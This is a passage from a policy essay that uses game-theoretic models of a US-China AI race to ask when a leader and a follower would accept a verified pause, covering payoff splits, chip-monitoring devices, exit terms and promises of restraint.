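If the pause instead preserves the 70–30 split, the leader gains 2.8 and the follower 1.2, so the leader is content and the follower may object. Under the formula, the follower refuses if k is above 0.75, however dangerous the race is. Catastrophe leaves no gap between the two countries, so the formula oddly implies that a follower with a k above this threshold would rather both perish than live with the smaller share.

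Some officials might prefer extinction to second place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that an AI race could revive the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". But a government that puts its own survival first should not think this way. And if governments resemble the people in Rousseau's experiments who looked only at their own position when they faced losses, their sensitivity to relative gains (k) should be low for a treaty that prevents a disaster.

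### How dangerous a rival's lead would be

A rival's larger gain is dangerous when there are few important states, when a state could win decisively or with few losses, and when gains can quickly be turned into military power. AI may meet all three conditions, but only the first seems fairly certain.

Advanced AI takes enormous computing power and scarce talent, and Roussel and colleagues think both are concentrated enough to justify a model with only two states. Other countries could still matter. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Few of these projects could compete with the leading American and Chinese companies, and the United States and China would probably still watch each other most closely. But a country outside the agreement could gain on both of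 them during a pause, so they share a reason to bring it in.

It is much less certain whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences impenetrable. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has replied that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if they were aided by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

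In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. If it couldn't, Powell's reasoning suggests that a large lead in AI would give it little power to threaten a nuclear state. But governments act on their own estimates, so a mistaken fear of a decisive advantage could still stop a treaty.

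AI could turn into military power quickly because software is easy to copy and can help improve itself. But drones and missile defences still need factories, and armies need time to learn to use them. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI spread through economies as gradually as Industrial Revolution technologies did, other states could probably keep rough military parity. Cyberattacks are more worrying because, as Aarne and Petrie think, better AI might improve them without any new physical weapons.

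The conditions that make a rival's lead frightening also make a race more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways to control the AI, and that a rival who expected the leap might attack first. In the example, a sudden leap would raise the winner's share but lower the chance of surviving the race.

A larger prize makes the leader less willing to pause, while greater danger makes it more willing. If winning a race gave it 95 per cent instead of 70, the chance of surviving would have to fall from 50 per cent to about 29 per cent for it to be as willing to pause as before. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to expect the danger to rise with the prize, but no good reason to expect it to rise that much.

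### What the models of an AI race assume

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same assumptions used to justify it, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care most about survival. They conclude that a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power in the winning country. Each state should therefore hold back if it expects the other to do so, as in the Stag Hunt. In their illustration, the payoff from cooperating is the same for both states, as is the payoff from racing, so neither can object that the other gains more.

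Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They argue that the United States might lose a race, provoke a war or lose control of AI, and that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding this. This supports some form of restraint, but they do not say which country would gain more from a particular limit.

The model by Roussel and colleagues includes a leader and a follower. Each chooses to race or to pause, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of a safe win. The results below, from their equations, assume evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything and little uncertainty about the technology.

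| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the benefit of a safe win | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects |

When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses for safety and the follower races to overtake it. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the follower races while the leader pauses, the follower's chance rises from 20 to about 53 per cent. The follower will prefer to pause too only if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.1 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

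That is a temptation to cheat, and verification could remove it. If the leader would see the violation and resume at once, the follower can only choose between a joint pause and a joint race. The leader's chance of winning is 80 per cent either way, because Roussel and colleagues assume that a joint pause leaves the odds unchanged. A joint race gives each state 85 per cent of what it would get from a joint pause, minus the expected loss from catastrophe. Both states therefore prefer a joint pause, however large the lead. The model doesn't include pauses that erode the lead, so it can't show whether a leader would refuse one.

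Gan's model has the same limitation. Aarne and Petrie also begin from an equal agreement, but they briefly consider what happens if one side starts ahead.

Their proposal is to put a secure processor alongside each AI chip, in a case that resists tampering. The processor could report what the chip was doing or block computations that broke agreed rules. To ask whether states would keep an agreement based on such devices, they give cooperation a value of 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, a state whose chance of winning is w will keep the agreement if

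U(1−d)w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 0.1, a state keeps the agreement if breaking it first would give it less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If the devices reveal violations quickly, a cheater should struggle to reach 74 per cent.

Devices that only report how chips are used would leave each country with many chips that it could switch to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Devices that enforce the rules would prevent a sudden exit, but a country that found a way around them would gain a larger advantage because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

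The same inequality shows when a leader would refuse to join at all. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, to the leader, slightly more than an equal agreement. The leader would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if the follower's concessions raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08. The follower could concede a lot and still be better off than in a race, which is worth only 0.27 to it.

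This is encouraging, but it depends on U being low. Aarne and Petrie say that if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, U would be between 2 and 10. At U = 2, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse an equal agreement unless the risk of catastrophe were at least 37.5 per cent. They also acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive than their model implies.

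### What the public objections are about

Political leaders and executives often say that their country must not lose the AI race. One way to sort these statements is to ask whether the speaker would still object to stopping if the rival verifiably stopped too.

| Speaker | Position | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, in 2025 | A moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China" | Acting alone |
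| Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, in 2026 | They would like slower development but worry that an international agreement may not be feasible | Possibly cheating |
| President Donald Trump, in 2026 | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Relative position, or a preference for racing |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in 2026 | The United States should "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" | Relative position |

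The think tank's objection, which Roussel and colleagues quote, does not apply to a pause that China also keeps, but Trump's may. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the United States was leading China and would "continue to do so". A president who wants to stay ahead might accept a freeze that preserved the American lead and reject one that let China catch up. He might also reject both kinds of freeze because he expects to win. Trump's words fit either view, and he was not responding to a specific treaty.

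Finke reports that Amodei and Hassabis worried about feasibility, which could mean that China would cheat, that it would not agree to the terms, or that politicians would not act. But in a 2024 essay Amodei had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Better inspection would not satisfy that goal, because it concerns relative power. Katzke and Futerman criticise the essay, arguing that it gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

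Katzke and Futerman describe Chinese strategists' idea of "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the great powers remain vulnerable to each other even though their forces are unequal. A freeze that left China seven months behind would be compatible with this as long as China's nuclear deterrent still worked. But China would have a strong reason to refuse a freeze if it thought the American lead already threatened that deterrent.

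Despite the slogans, the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government determined to deny China every gain in AI would not do that, although one that wanted the revenue might. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. The slogans show that relative position matters to some influential Americans, but they do not show that either government would reject a balanced limit.

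### Evening out the gains

The simplest remedy for unequal gains is to change the split. In the example where the chance of surviving a race is 50 per cent, a pause creates 4 extra units of value. If the leader kept about 61 per cent of the total, each country would gain 2 units and both would accept at any k. Both would accept some other splits too, but the range of acceptable splits narrows as k rises.

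| k for both countries | Leader's share that both would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39 to 83 per cent |
| 1 | 54 to 68 per cent |
| 2 | 57 to 65 per cent |
| 4 | 59 to 63 per cent |

Negotiators cannot fix each country's share of the future gains from AI in a treaty, but they could set a ratio of chips or data centres. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan, but Japan eventually gave notice that it would leave. A ratio for chips would also be harder to rely on, because better algorithms can let a country do much more with the same chips.

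The two governments would also have to agree on how dangerous a race would be. If the chance of surviving it were 80 per cent instead of 50, the split that gave them equal gains would leave the leader with about 68 per cent instead of 61. The leader therefore has a reason to understate the danger, and the follower has a reason to exaggerate it.

Sharing the benefits of AI could make a country more willing to accept a smaller share of the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leader could give other countries lasting access to its best models, perhaps at a market price. The devices they describe could let a country run a model privately without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. Automatically enforcing the leader's commitment to share would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model until the leader had shared it. The two countries could also develop the most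 advanced AI together, or each could hold a veto over the other's largest training runs. The follower could use its veto to bargain for access.

Sharing safety research is easier, because no country wants its rival to lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues compare it to the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But making the race safer can make a pause less attractive. If shared research raised the chance of surviving a race from 50 to 60 per cent and changed nothing else, the leader in the first example would refuse the pause at any k above 0.5, rather than only above 1.32. The research would still be worth sharing, since it would protect both countries if talks failed.

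Countries that lead in AI and those behind them are likely to want different guarantees. Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer to promise that its AI will not threaten other countries' independence, because it could then keep most of the benefits of being ahead. A follower may prefer limits that preserve the balance of power, and it has a reason to insist on them early, while its military and economic strength still gives it leverage.

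### Exit terms and promises of restraint

A leader may accept a pause more readily if it knows when and how the pause can end. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for allowing more powerful AI. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

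Finke bases the notice period on how quickly data centres can be built. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. But if an exit ended the limit, the member with more chips and better researchers would probably move ahead again. The leading country might like this, but a country that was behind could see the pause as a short delay before it lost. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to resume.

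A follower might accept a lasting gap if the leader could credibly promise not to exploit it. Such a promise would lower k, because the follower would have less to fear from the same gap. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make this promise even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. They identify two basic difficulties. A penalty that seems large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And a government that intends to show restraint may change its mind or be replaced by one with no such intention.

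A sacrifice made to show good faith would not help much, because a country that planned to dominate its rivals would make it too. Such a country would have even more to gain from preventing an attack before its AI was ready. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in Patell and Guest's model it must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Suppose both countries survive the pause in the example, with 5.5 units for the leader and 4.5 for the follower. Deterring the leader from taking everything would require a penalty of at least 4.5 units, most of what the leader owns.

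One way to create a penalty is to place valuable assets in escrow with a third party that can withhold them if the owner breaks its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a country with a decisive advantage might be able to recover its chips by force, and the United States is unlikely to give a foreign government that much power over it.

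Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and AI systems that refuse to help with conquest. Both would need major technical advances. A leader could still build new systems without the restrictions, or use a civilian AI to invent a weapon that the promise did not cover.

Promises can do more when the danger is uncertain. A follower may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy its rivals. If each of these independently has an even chance, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Measures that cut the last chance to one in four would halve the overall danger. Patell and Guest suggest stronger congressional control over the use of force, among other steps. Such measures might persuade a follower to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused, but they could not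 reassure one that was already sure the United States planned to dominate it.

### When verification exposes the gap

Better verification would make several of these terms more practical. Inspectors who can count chips can check a ratio as well as an equal limit. The devices that Aarne and Petrie propose could help confirm that a follower had received the model it was due. A leader could also prove that the chips it had placed abroad were real and working.

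Inspection is much less useful for judging what a country will do with its lawful gains. Patell and Guest note that a rival would have to verify that the country's known AI systems could not help with an attack and that it had no hidden ones. Even then, an AI system that passed every test might design an ordinary industrial product with a military use.

Verification could also make a treaty harder to reach by revealing how far apart the countries are. Suppose the follower expects a pause to lead to a 55–45 split, but inspections show that the leader would keep 70 per cent. If the follower's k is 1, it would accept the pause before the inspections and refuse it afterwards. According to Roussel and colleagues, earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make an AI race more dangerous by encouraging developers to neglect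 safety. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about the gap to make a moratorium easier to sustain, though they have not yet modelled this.

However, uncertainty about relative strength can also be dangerous. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could go to war because each overestimated its own strength. A country that learned how far behind it was might reject a deal it had been ready to sign, or it might drop an unrealistic demand for parity.

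Inspections can change the gap between the leading country and the follower as well as reveal it. The agreement in Plan A requires developers to make their research transparent, which would help inspectors but also let the follower learn how the leader's models work. A leader that wanted to preserve its advantage would object to this even if it trusted the inspectors. An inspection system that reported only whether each country was complying would protect the leader's methods and keep the size of its lead private. But inspectors could not use such a report to check whether the gains were balanced, so the two governments would have to decide how much more to reveal.
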